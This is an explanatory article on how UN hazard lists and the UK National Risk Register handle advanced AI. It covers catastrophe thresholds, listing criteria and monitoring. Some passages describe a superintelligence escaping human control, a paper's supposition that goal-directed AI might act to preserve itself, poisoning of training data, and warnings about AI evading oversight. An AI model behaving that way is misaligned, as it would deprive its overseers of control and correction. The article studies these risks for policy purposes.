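# Advanced AI as a Global Catastrophic Hazard: Risk Catalogues, Novelty and the Monitoring of Events That Have Not Yet Happened

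## Background: hazards, global catastrophes and superintelligence

Governments, United Nations bodies and research institutes publish risk catalogues, which are lists of things that could cause a disaster, from floods and earthquakes to pandemics and chemical spills. Planners use them to decide what to prepare for, and scientists use them to agree on names, so that "flood" means the same thing in different countries' records. Some catalogues now include artificial intelligence (AI) and others do not. This is partly due to disagreement about what AI might do and partly due to differences in vocabulary, because "hazard", "catastrophe" and "AI" itself mean different things in different catalogues.

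### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

In disaster planning, a hazard is something that could cause harm, and risk is the harm expected from it. The standard definitions come from the United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), and the General Assembly adopted them in February 2017. Under these definitions, a hazard is any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury or other damage to health, property damage, social and economic disruption, or environmental harm.

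In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking of the ground. Exposure is the people, houses, roads and factories in the area that shakes. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm, such as brick walls with no steel ties. The UN definitions add capacity, the strengths and resources a community can draw on, such as trained rescue teams. Disaster risk is the potential loss over a stated period, as a function of all four. A strong earthquake under an empty desert is a severe hazard but poses almost no risk, while the same shaking under a city of old brick houses can kill tens of thousands of people. Builders can lower that risk by making the walls stronger, even though the hazard stays the same.

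These terms were developed for physical events and fit software awkwardly. The UN text characterises each hazard by its location, intensity or magnitude, frequency and probability. Seismologists can estimate all of these, at least roughly, for a well-studied fault. But a computer program can run anywhere, the people who depend on it need not live in any "hazard-prone area", and a failure that has never happened has no observed frequency. Separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability is still useful. If criminals use an AI model to attack hospitals, the attack is the hazard, hospitals that run on networked computers are exposed, and those with unpatched software are vulnerable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for US policymakers, uses a similar scheme from national security work: threat (who acts and why), vulnerability, and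 consequence.

### Global catastrophic risk and its thresholds

No agreed threshold separates a global catastrophe from a lesser disaster. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They exclude an event that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, but include one that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region of the world escapes it. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those points because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. By the 10-million-death threshold, many past events were global catastrophes, including the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

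Readers have tended to treat the upper figure as a minimum. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, reports the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars "or more", which excludes an event that kills three million people, a case the editors had left undecided. Baum also gives the usual shorthand for risk, probability multiplied by magnitude, and notes that global catastrophic risks are the ones of highest magnitude, whatever their probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills 10 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, the same as a hazard that reliably kills 10,000 people every year. Both have the same risk by that formula, but only the rare event could be a global catastrophe.

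*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It surveyed 272 AI specialists, who rated 24 AI risks on a severity scale from 1 to 5. The top level, "catastrophic", begins at more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The threshold for deaths is a tenth of that for the clear case in the 2008 book, and the financial threshold is a hundredth. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005, though nobody counts it as a global catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria for this level may not be equally severe, and that authoritarian "lock-in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. These definitions matter when interpreting the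 survey's finding that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

Other researchers instead set the threshold as a share of the world's population, commonly a tenth. That is now more than 800 million deaths, about eighty times the figure in the 2008 book and eight hundred times the one in the survey. A probability of "AI catastrophe" means very little unless its author states which threshold it uses.

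Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as the subset of global catastrophic risks that threaten to make "Earth-originating intelligent life" extinct, or to drastically and permanently reduce how well that life can go. The damage must be permanent. The Black Death was a catastrophe but not an existential one, because Europe recovered after losing a large part of its population. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown could still qualify even if it killed far fewer people. Bostrom and Cirkovic conclude that any precautions must be taken in advance, because nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe or learn from it afterward.

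Under their wording, human extinction might not count as the extinction they describe if a machine intelligence replaced humanity, because the machine would itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth. A safer definition of existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

The 2008 book already had a chapter on AI, as an example of a risk that would arise only if certain technologies came to exist. The editors were willing to include dangers that might turn out not to be real. They compare such a danger to a lion that may or may not be in a cave. Someone who doesn't know whether the cave is empty can have good reason to stay out.

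### Machine learning and superintelligence

Every AI model now in use is a machine-learning system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from patterns learned from data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Artificial superintelligence is a possible future system that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments; Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent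 machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Good did not present the explosion mainly as a hazard.

The best-known case for treating superintelligence as a hazard is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest", and argues that catastrophe is the likely default if people build one without great care. Wilks (2019), in a public lecture, questioned whether the idea deserved its revival, tracing it through Turing and Good and arguing that science fiction had helped to motivate Bostrom's book. The idea's origins do not affect Good's argument, whose weak step is the assumption that each machine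 can build a better one at a steady or rising pace.

Since 2014, some definitions of superintelligence have become stricter and others looser. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a very high standard. It first defines human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. Systems that beat everyone in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not count. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) uses a looser description from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of many AI models that work together and finish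 weeks-long tasks unsupervised. Such a system could still fall far short of DeepMind's standard.

Present systems have come a long way towards the looser picture. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for any computer. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that one of those refutations came with a computer-checked proof. In software, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let a user gain extra privileges, and drafted the patches. The most ambitious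 of these runs are expensive. But if the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year, which the DeepMind report considers conservative, a run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. The same report judges current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. The Federation of American Scientists similarly notes that AI performs well on some tasks but fails significantly on others, and that success in a test does not guarantee reliable work outside it.

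A catalogue entry called "AI" may refer to software that millions of people already use or to a machine that does not exist. The Federation of American Scientists finds three views in policy debates: AI is mostly hype, it is a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions absorb over decades, or it is a path to systems beyond human control. An author who holds the second view may write an entry about fraud, cyberattacks and faked video, and can support it with records of incidents. An author who holds the third may write about superintelligence, which has to be supported mostly by argument and trends in capability. Two catalogues can therefore both list AI while their editors disagree about what the hazard is, and an editor can leave out superintelligence while taking cyberattacks very seriously.

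Even a careful entry can combine the two. The survey by Saeri and colleagues has an entry called "dangerous capabilities", which covers mass harm caused by malicious people, by AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, and by malfunction. It overlaps with a separate entry for weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI model that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both.

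### The main routes to an AI catastrophe

Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe follow one of four routes, though a real event might combine several.

- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or to attack a power grid.
- Accident: an AI system in an important role fails in a way that nobody intended, and the failure spreads.
- Loss of control: AI systems act outside anyone's control, and people have no clear way to regain it.
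- Gradual erosion of human institutions: people and organisations hand over one decision after another until they can no longer steer the result.

Misuse and accidents require only a capable machine-learning system and someone hostile or careless. Writers on superintelligence mostly have loss of control in mind, although a system could in principle escape control well before it surpassed everyone at everything. Gradual erosion is the hardest to fit into a list of hazards, because it may involve no event at all. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the expert survey, includes a version of it under "loss of human agency and autonomy", where people delegate key decisions to AI and end up disempowered.

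### Listing a hazard and watching it

A risk catalogue is any published list of hazards or risks, ranked or unranked. A risk register is a catalogue that a government or organisation keeps for its own use, with a score and an assigned manager for each entry. A monitoring framework tracks chosen indicators of a hazard and specifies the response when they change. For earthquakes, a catalogue would contain the definition, and a register would contain a score and the name of the responsible ministry. A monitoring framework would consist of seismometers, the people who read them, and a rule for when to sound the alarm.

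In United Nations terminology, an early warning system has four parts: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, an official source that issues the warning, and preparedness among those who receive it. If one part fails, the whole system can fail, as when instruments detect a hazard but the town at risk has no plan for responding.

Experts may recognise and list a hazard that hardly anyone monitors, so its inclusion does not guarantee a warning. The best-known international list, the *Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), describes 282 hazards. It comes from UNDRR, the UN's disaster-reduction office, and the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations. Users asked for a section on precursors, indicators and forecasting, but warning systems vary between countries, and they are very well established for weather, water and geological hazards but less developed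 for others. The editors therefore settled for a narrower section on which agencies usually monitor each hazard and how.

Governments can also start monitoring AI without putting it on an official list of hazards or waiting for experts to agree on whether superintelligence is possible. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the US government track a small set of AI indicators, including how fast the technology spreads, how long a task AI systems can carry out on their own, and how much AI contributes to research and development. It also recommends tying each indicator to a decision point, so that officials know in advance what they must do if it changes.

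## What the UN hazard list admits, and why AI is not on it

In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted the Sendai Framework, a fifteen-year plan for reducing disaster losses. It calls on them to assess their exposure to "all hazards" but does not list them. Governments that reported their losses to UNDRR chose from a menu of 74 hazards or typed in their own. By October 2019 they had reported 1,200 hazards, according to UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020). Many were duplicates, spelled differently or written in Arabic instead of English. UNDRR reduced the list to 318 and warned that the result was not a scientific product.

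By then UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC) had set up a working group to write a proper list. The group consulted more than 500 experts, published a list of 302 hazards in 2020 and added a Hazard Information Profile for each in 2021. Each profile gives a definition, usually from the responsible UN agency, and the hazard's drivers, impacts and references. A revision by 330 authors and reviewers in 2025 reduced the list to 281 hazards, according to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), though a preliminary text had 282. Much of the reduction came from merging profiles. For example, the first edition had four tsunami profiles, separated by cause, and the new edition has one.

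The eight hazard types stayed the same. The 2025 figures below come from PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), the full list on UNDRR's information website.

| Type | 2020 | 2025 | Examples in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorological and hydrological | 60 | 53 | Drought, tsunami |
| Extraterrestrial | 9 | 10 | Solar flares, space debris |
| Geological | 35 | 25 | Earthquake, lava flows |
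| Environmental | 24 | 24 | Wildfires, sea level rise |
| Chemical | 25 | 27 | Asbestos, ammonium nitrate |
| Biological | 88 | 83 | Cholera, snakebite |
| Technological | 53 | 50 | Dam failure, malware |
| Societal | 8 | 9 | Armed conflict, financial shock |

One of the list's main uses is keeping consistent records of disasters. When a river floods, an official can record the event in a disaster-loss database under the code MH0604, along with the deaths and the cost. An analyst in another country can then compare it with other floods under the same code. The list supplies the hazard names for the Sendai Framework's online monitor and for UNDRR's system for tracking losses. The Red Cross federation, IFRC, refers to the 2025 codes in its scheme for disaster data. The ISC's data committee, CODATA, says in its notice *From wildfires and earthquakes to cyberattacks and pandemics* that a machine-readable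 version will make it easier for databases to use the profiles consistently.

A list for recording losses suits hazards that have already caused them, but governments also use this one for planning. Officials in the Maldives matched local hazard names to the list's profiles, compared them with disaster statistics and projections of future risk, and used the results in their disaster strategy for 2024–2030. A government that starts from the list will not find AI on it, although UNDRR lets each country add its own hazards.

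### Three criteria and three exclusions

The UN definition of a hazard is so broad that a list of everything that meets it would never end. The working group therefore admitted a hazard only if it also met three criteria:

- It has the potential to affect a community. A danger that strikes individuals one at a time does not qualify, however serious it is for them.
- Proactive and reactive measures are available, so that people can do something about it before, during and after the event.
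- It has measurable spatial and temporal components, which means that someone can state where and when it occurs.

The group also excluded complex human activities where it could not identify a single hazard or a small set of hazards. It left compound and cascading hazards, such as a volcanic eruption that causes a landslide that causes a tsunami, for later work. It also excluded underlying drivers, conditions that raise exposure or vulnerability or reduce a society's capacity to cope. Poverty is one such driver, and the group's main example is climate change.

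UNDRR publicly assessed four candidates for its hazard list. Measles met every criterion. So did electronic waste, which has no moment of onset because its harm depends on the amount and toxicity of the waste that builds up at disposal sites. The group rejected thunderstorm asthma because it tends to affect individuals and there was no specific way to prevent it. It also rejected self-directed violence because separate cases do not disrupt a community as an epidemic does, though "suicide cluster" has a hazard profile.

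The group had a lot of room for judgement. It gave a global financial crisis as an example of a hazard too complex to include, but "financial shock" is on the list. It counted complex supply chains among the underlying drivers, but the 2025 list has an entry for supply chain failure. The list includes sea level rise and ocean acidification but not climate change. In practice, it leaves out the broad process and includes some narrower part of it that an official can define and record.

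### Where AI would fall on the 2025 list

None of the 281 entries is for AI. The nearest are the seven cyber hazards that PreventionWeb's *Cyber Hazards* defines. Four are malware, data breach, denial of service and cyberbullying. The other three are supply chain attacks, in which the intruder gets in through a supplier's product; social engineering, which means persuading someone to reveal information or do something for an illegitimate purpose; and "advanced persistent threats", which come from skilled adversaries with large resources who attack by several routes.

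AI could play a part in all seven entries, but they describe what an attacker does, and the tool makes little difference. An official would record a wave of fraudulent emails as social engineering whether a person or a model had written them, so the loss database would not show whether AI was involved.

Accidents fit the list less well than attacks do. The first edition had eight cyber entries, including misconfiguration of software. In 2025 the technological team kept three and reorganised the other five into four new ones, and these four are all normally forms of attack. If an AI system locked a hospital out of its records by mistake, the event might still count as denial of service, because that definition includes the loss of access but not the motive. Otherwise the official would have to record the consequence, under "power outage" or a profile such as UNDRR's *Critical Infrastructure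 Failure*.

UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), the technical report on the revision, gives no reason for AI's absence. It mentions machine learning as a way to help software use the profiles. How the revision was carried out may partly explain the omission. The International Science Council described the project as a "light-touch review". The organisations leading the technological team were the Green Climate Fund, the UN's telecommunications and environment agencies, and Rina, an engineering and certification company. UNDRR had already conceded in 2020 that disaster-reduction networks do not necessarily include experts on the less traditional hazards. None of this proves why AI is missing, but it makes oversight or lack of time about as plausible as a considered rejection.

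### "Hazards with Escalation Potential"

UNDRR had published a paper that treats AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which of the original 302 hazards could escalate that far. They used the common threshold of a tenth of the world's population, or a change in humanity's course from which recovery is possible. UNDRR and the ISC produced the paper with two groups that specialise in extreme risks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The Simon Institute paid for the survey and the literature review.

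The survey went to specialists in all eight types of hazard, and Stauffer and colleagues used 254 responses. They ranked each hazard by the share of its respondents who thought it could escalate. For international armed conflict, 26 people said yes and nobody said no, which gave it 100%. Flash floods split 38 to 39 and got 49%. The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
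- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation agents
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards of the "internet of things" (networked devices)
- international armed conflict
- environmental degradation from conflict

This ranking is weak evidence. Stauffer and colleagues dropped only hazards with fewer than five responses, so a hazard on which all five respondents agreed could rank above one on which nearly all of fifty did. Algal blooms made the top ten and meteorite impact did not, even though the paper uses an asteroid strike as its example of an event that could directly wipe out humanity.

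AI could not appear in the ranking because it was not among the 302 hazards. Respondents named AI and climate change as drivers of global risk that the profiles lacked, though the paper does not give the number who did so. Stauffer and colleagues thought the two were missing "likely because" each groups together a collection of hazards, or because they are emerging. This conjecture about the first edition is the closest thing to an explanation of AI's absence from anyone connected with the list. The working group had explained the absence of climate change by describing it as an underlying driver.

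Stauffer and colleagues describe AI hazards as mainly technological, but also biological if someone uses AI to engineer a pathogen, and social if AI feeds conflict, mass surveillance or an economic crash. They call AI a "transformative process" that can worsen other hazards, and also an existential risk "in and of itself". They support the first claim with several examples, such as automated decisions that escalate a crisis between states or fail to spot a new outbreak. They offer much less support for the second, which rests on the possibility that future goal-directed systems might learn to improve or preserve themselves in pursuit of aims that nobody can inspect. Their examples of powerful systems are early versions of ChatGPT, Gato and Bing Chat, so the paper reflects AI as it stood in early 2023.

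They suggested that the revision of the profiles, then under way, could take these findings into account. The revisers almost certainly knew of the suggestion, because Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance of the ISC worked on both documents. The revisers added new hazards, including space debris and tunnel failure, but not AI.

### Two AI cases against the criteria

Neither UNDRR nor the ISC has published a test of AI against the criteria, so readers should not take the verdicts below as their reasons for leaving AI off the list. In the first case, an AI system like today's disrupts a regional power grid, either because it makes an error while helping to run the grid or because an attacker uses it to break in. In the second, an artificial superintelligence escapes human control.

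| Test | AI system disrupts a grid | Superintelligence escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the UN definition | Passes | Passes, if such a system is possible |
| Can affect a community | Passes | Passes |
| Measures available | Passes | Unclear |
| Measurable in space and time | Passes | Unclear |
| Not too complex | Passes if the entry is narrow | Unclear |
| Not compound or cascading | Unclear | Unclear |
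| Not an underlying driver | Passes | Passes |

The grid case is fairly easy. A blackout affects everyone in the region, and engineers can say when it began and how far it spread. They can test the software in advance, keep manual controls and restore power afterwards. An entry called "AI" would probably be too broad, but "failure of an AI system in critical infrastructure" is no vaguer than several entries already on the list.

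It is unclear whether the hazard is the AI failure or the blackout it causes. The revisers merged the tsunami profiles because a tsunami has the same characteristics and impacts whatever triggers it, and by that reasoning a blackout caused by AI would count simply as a blackout. But malware has its own profile, even though much of its harm also consists of outages. That profile is useful because the defences against malware differ from those against, say, ice on power lines. The same argument would support a separate entry for AI failures.

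A superintelligence easily meets the first criterion. The criterion sets no minimum probability for the "potential" to affect a community, so an editor could accept that a superintelligence has this potential while doubting that anyone will build one soon. An editor who thought it impossible would reject it earlier, under the UN definition, which requires that a hazard "may" cause harm.

The second criterion is much harder to apply. Proactive measures include testing a system before release, limiting its access to networks, or deciding not to build it. But loss of control means that people have no clear way to regain it, so the most obvious reactive measure is unavailable by definition. The working group explains the criterion generously, saying that it "implies that proactive and reactive measures could be developed or applied in future". On that reading, a superintelligence passes if research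 might one day produce a remedy or a way to limit the damage. Yet when the group rejected thunderstorm asthma, it cited the lack of specific preventive measures at the time and did not ask whether doctors might develop some. If editors applied the criterion that strictly, a superintelligence could fail.

The limits of an AI hazard in space and time are also hard to define. Software can run in many data centres at once, its copies might spread before anyone noticed, and a permanent loss of control would have no end date. Investigators might still be able to date the escape and locate the computers involved. UNDRR accepts that many biological, technological and societal hazards do not occur as well-defined events, and its list includes drought, which develops over months.

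A superintelligence escaping control would be a single event, but it could cause harm through a pathogen, a cyberattack, captured weapons or something nobody has thought of, so it looks like both a complex process and a cascade. War also does damage in many ways, including hunger and disease, yet international armed conflict has a profile in the UN list.

The exclusion of underlying drivers applies more to AI in general than to either case. UNDRR's examples of drivers include the "limited, or increased, availability of technology", which describes the spread of AI through an economy quite well, but not a particular failure or escape. Whether AI matters more as a driver or amplifier of other hazards is a separate question.

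So the published criteria do not clearly exclude either case. There is a good argument for including the grid failure, and whether the superintelligence qualifies depends on how strictly the editors interpret the criteria.

### Meteorites, chemicals and the weight of past events

The list includes hazards that are very rare. *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* says asteroid impacts can cause mass extinction, though only "extremely rarely", and the list has entries for meteorite impact and near-Earth objects. UNDRR's *Meteorite Impact* covers objects ranging from stones that fall on a small area to bodies more than 100 metres across, which threaten areas of tens to hundreds of kilometres. Its main example is the object, about 17 to 20 metres wide, that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in February 2013. The shock wave injured about 1,500 people and damaged 7,200 buildings.

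Small impacts like this one help scientists understand large ones. Physicists can estimate how much energy a bigger object would release, and astronomers can track its orbit and calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth. Space agencies also plan for deflection, and UNDRR describes an advisory group that recommends specific responses to an asteroid threat. The meteorite profile nevertheless has "Not Applicable" under risk management, although the list is supposed to contain only hazards that people can do something about. There are also plenty of small AI failures, but no accepted theory connects the errors of a present system to the behaviour of a superintelligence. The comparison shows that a catastrophe need not be frequent to belong on the list, but not what to do when small failures may not be a guide to the catastrophe.

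UNDRR and ISC report that the chemical team, in reviewing specific hazards, "paid particular attention to the scale and frequency of past events". Ammonium nitrate got its own profile because of the number and size of its explosions. Incidents with phosphine tend to be much smaller, so it now falls under a general profile for toxic gases. This was one team's practice, not a fourth criterion. It was sensible, since the main chemical register contains more than 160 million substances and the team had to choose somehow.

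Judging hazards by past disasters works poorly for unprecedented risks, because they all score zero. Even a real danger can easily be missing from a short record. A disaster that strikes on average once in 200 years has a 78% chance of not occurring in any given 50-year period. The record is even less informative about superintelligence, because no such machine has ever existed. The absence of past disasters therefore cannot show whether one would be safe or dangerous, and an editor who wants to list it has to rely on other evidence.

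A record of past harm, on the other hand, can keep a hazard on the list after most of the danger has gone. Smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease, still have profiles although vaccination campaigns eradicated them years ago. There is still reason to keep the profiles, because laboratories hold samples of both viruses.

UNDRR acknowledges that historical records can be a misleading guide to hazards. It notes that the December 2004 tsunami had no historical precedent on its scale in the Indian Ocean, and that the region rapidly developed its ability to issue warnings only afterwards. It advises planners to consider earthquakes and heatwaves even in places with no recorded history of them. But all these hazards were familiar from other parts of the world, whereas a superintelligence would have no precedent anywhere.

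### Monitoring and the next revision

The monitoring section, new in the 2025 profiles, describes a full system for meteorites. Observers send telescope readings to a shared centre, and three systems (one European, one at NASA and one run by a company) calculate the chance of impact. An international network informs governments if an object looks threatening.

Few hazards have anything so complete. The team for societal hazards found that, apart from financial shock, most of these hazards give no clear sign of the event that will trigger them, but civil unrest and stampedes are still on the list. A hazard can therefore get a profile without a known precursor, and the lack of an agreed warning sign for loss of control would not by itself disqualify AI.

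UNDRR and ISC recommend that future reviews take a "deeper dive" into some categories to identify emerging hazards, but they do not specify which categories. The same recommendation calls for continued consolidation of the list, which works against adding entries. The new codes at least make additions easier. Each code has two letters for the type, two digits for the cluster and two for the hazard. The cyber cluster ends at TL0107, so an AI hazard could become TL0108 without changing any other entry.

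The revision also introduced "chapeau" profiles, which give general information about a family of hazards, including those without their own profile. The one for toxic gases, for example, covers phosphine. This format would suit AI, which weakens one explanation Stauffer and colleagues offered for its absence, that AI groups many hazards together. Their other explanation was that AI is an emerging hazard, and the next review is supposed to look into emerging hazards.

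A definition may be harder to find. The working group wanted each definition to come from the highest available authority and to reflect scientific consensus. The UN's telecommunications agency had published a definition of malware in 2008. A profile on AI failures in infrastructure could probably borrow from existing engineering standards, but specialists have not yet agreed on what "superintelligence" means.

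## Acute or chronic: AI in national risk registers

The UN list names hazards, but each government must judge how likely they are and who should deal with them. Many record their answers in a national risk register. The United Kingdom is a useful case because it has published a register since 2008 and explains much of the method behind it. Its officials class AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem like climate change, and treat it separately from acute risks such as the floods, blackouts and terrorist attacks that fill the register. But in September 2026 the AI minister announced funding for a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The UK normally prepares emergency responses for acute risks, so the new team is hard to reconcile with classing AI as a chronic one.

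### How officials score a risk

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. To qualify, a risk must threaten the country's safety, security or critical systems "at a national level", according to the register. Officials consult experts inside and outside government to identify possible risks. Each risk then goes to a lead department, the one that handles the subject day to day, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The energy department, for example, leads on a national power outage.

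The lead department first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk once officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a pandemic in which half the population falls ill, and a river flood that covers a large urban area for two weeks and cuts off its electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Officials use these scenarios for planning rather than prediction, so that a hospital or a council can prepare for something specific, such as how many staff could be off sick at once.

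The next step is to estimate likelihood, the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious acts, because those threats change faster. The scale runs from 1, for a chance below 0.2%, to 5, for anything above 25%. An accident that happens about once in 2,500 years falls on the border between 1 and 2. Departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, analysts weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

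Impact also gets a score from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the department's work.

This scale stops well short of a global catastrophe. A score of 3 for impact allows for up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. A national power outage and a major loss of drinking water both score 5, which the UK calls "catastrophic", and an event that killed a tenth of the world's population could score no higher. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, scores also mainly reflect harm within the UK, even when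 the event happens abroad. These limits matter little to a council preparing for power cuts, but they mean the register could list a superintelligence and still give readers no idea of the scale of the danger.

### AI in the register, 2023 to 2026

AI first appeared in the UK's National Risk Register in the 2023 edition. Tech Monitor reported that officials described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute", but they named only slow harms. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* mentions misinformation, disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

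In the same edition the government separated chronic risks from acute ones. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended this after a review led by the engineer Joan Cordiner, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*. The Cabinet Office said that leaving chronic risks out would make the register easier for emergency planners to use, and that these risks needed a separate process. Classifying AI as chronic therefore meant that a different group of officials would assess it in a different way, not that it was less dangerous than an acute risk such as a flood.

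That process produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. AI is one of its 26 risks, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance, plant pests and an ageing population. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that probability and impact scores work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. They instead reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The AI entry therefore has no likelihood, impact score or reasonable worst-case scenario, and readers cannot use it to compare AI with a pandemic or a dam collapse.

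The two documents are also updated at different rates. Departments can now revise the entry for an acute risk whenever the evidence changes, but the *Chronic Risks Analysis* stays fixed between editions. Ministers plan to publish the next edition before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. AI is changing much faster than that. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that the length of cyber tasks the models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is a more than fivefold increase each year, and the newest models were ahead of the trend. The AI entry was out of date within a year, whereas an entry on plant pests can probably wait four years for a revision.

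The government updated the register on 14 July 2026 and said that it had added seven risks. Its guide names these:

- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas network

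The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) also gives a total of seven additions but includes a cyberattack on police systems, which is not among the guide's seven. None of these eight additions is about AI itself, and neither is any entry in the 2025 edition's list of contents.

The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to the spread of more sophisticated AI, and the guide notes that AI can automate attacks, speed them up and make them possible for less skilled people. Whenever officials update the register, each department must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks it owns. For example, a department responsible for water could rate a cyberattack as more likely because AI has made attackers more capable. This rule is sensible and may do more practical good than a separate AI entry, but a reader who sees only the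 final score can't tell how much of it is due to AI.

The register's scores can also seem at odds with ministers' warnings. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new attacks on data, water and police systems each have a 5–25% chance, which is "highly unlikely" on the register's scale. *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is ‘extremely likely’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used those words and warned that public bodies and companies were not ready. Both could be right, since the register scores a few specific scenarios and Narayan was speaking of serious breaches in general. Still, a company that looked only at the register might feel safer than the minister intended.

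### The 2025 entry and loss of control

The four-page AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* focuses on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Much of it concerns harms that were already happening. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, especially about vulnerable people. Attackers can insert harmful data to corrupt a model's output. Criminals use AI for fraud and to make child sexual abuse material, and others use it to produce convincing disinformation. The entry also covers privacy, copyright and energy use.

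It identifies repetitive roles in finance and insurance as the easiest to automate and notes that the government could lose tax revenue if fewer people work. Its two long-term uncertainties are the eventual scale of job losses and an arms race in which countries pursue AI for military and economic advantage and find it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. A diagram connects AI to two acute risks. One is cyberattacks, and the other is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, since someone might use a frontier model to design a bioweapon.

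The entry does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. Every deliberate attack it describes has a person behind it. The omission is odd because the same document advises businesses that want to run their own workshops on chronic risks to look 20 years ahead and beyond, and to start with an exercise in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable".

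Parts of the government were already worried about losing control of AI. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that in a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The peer also quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

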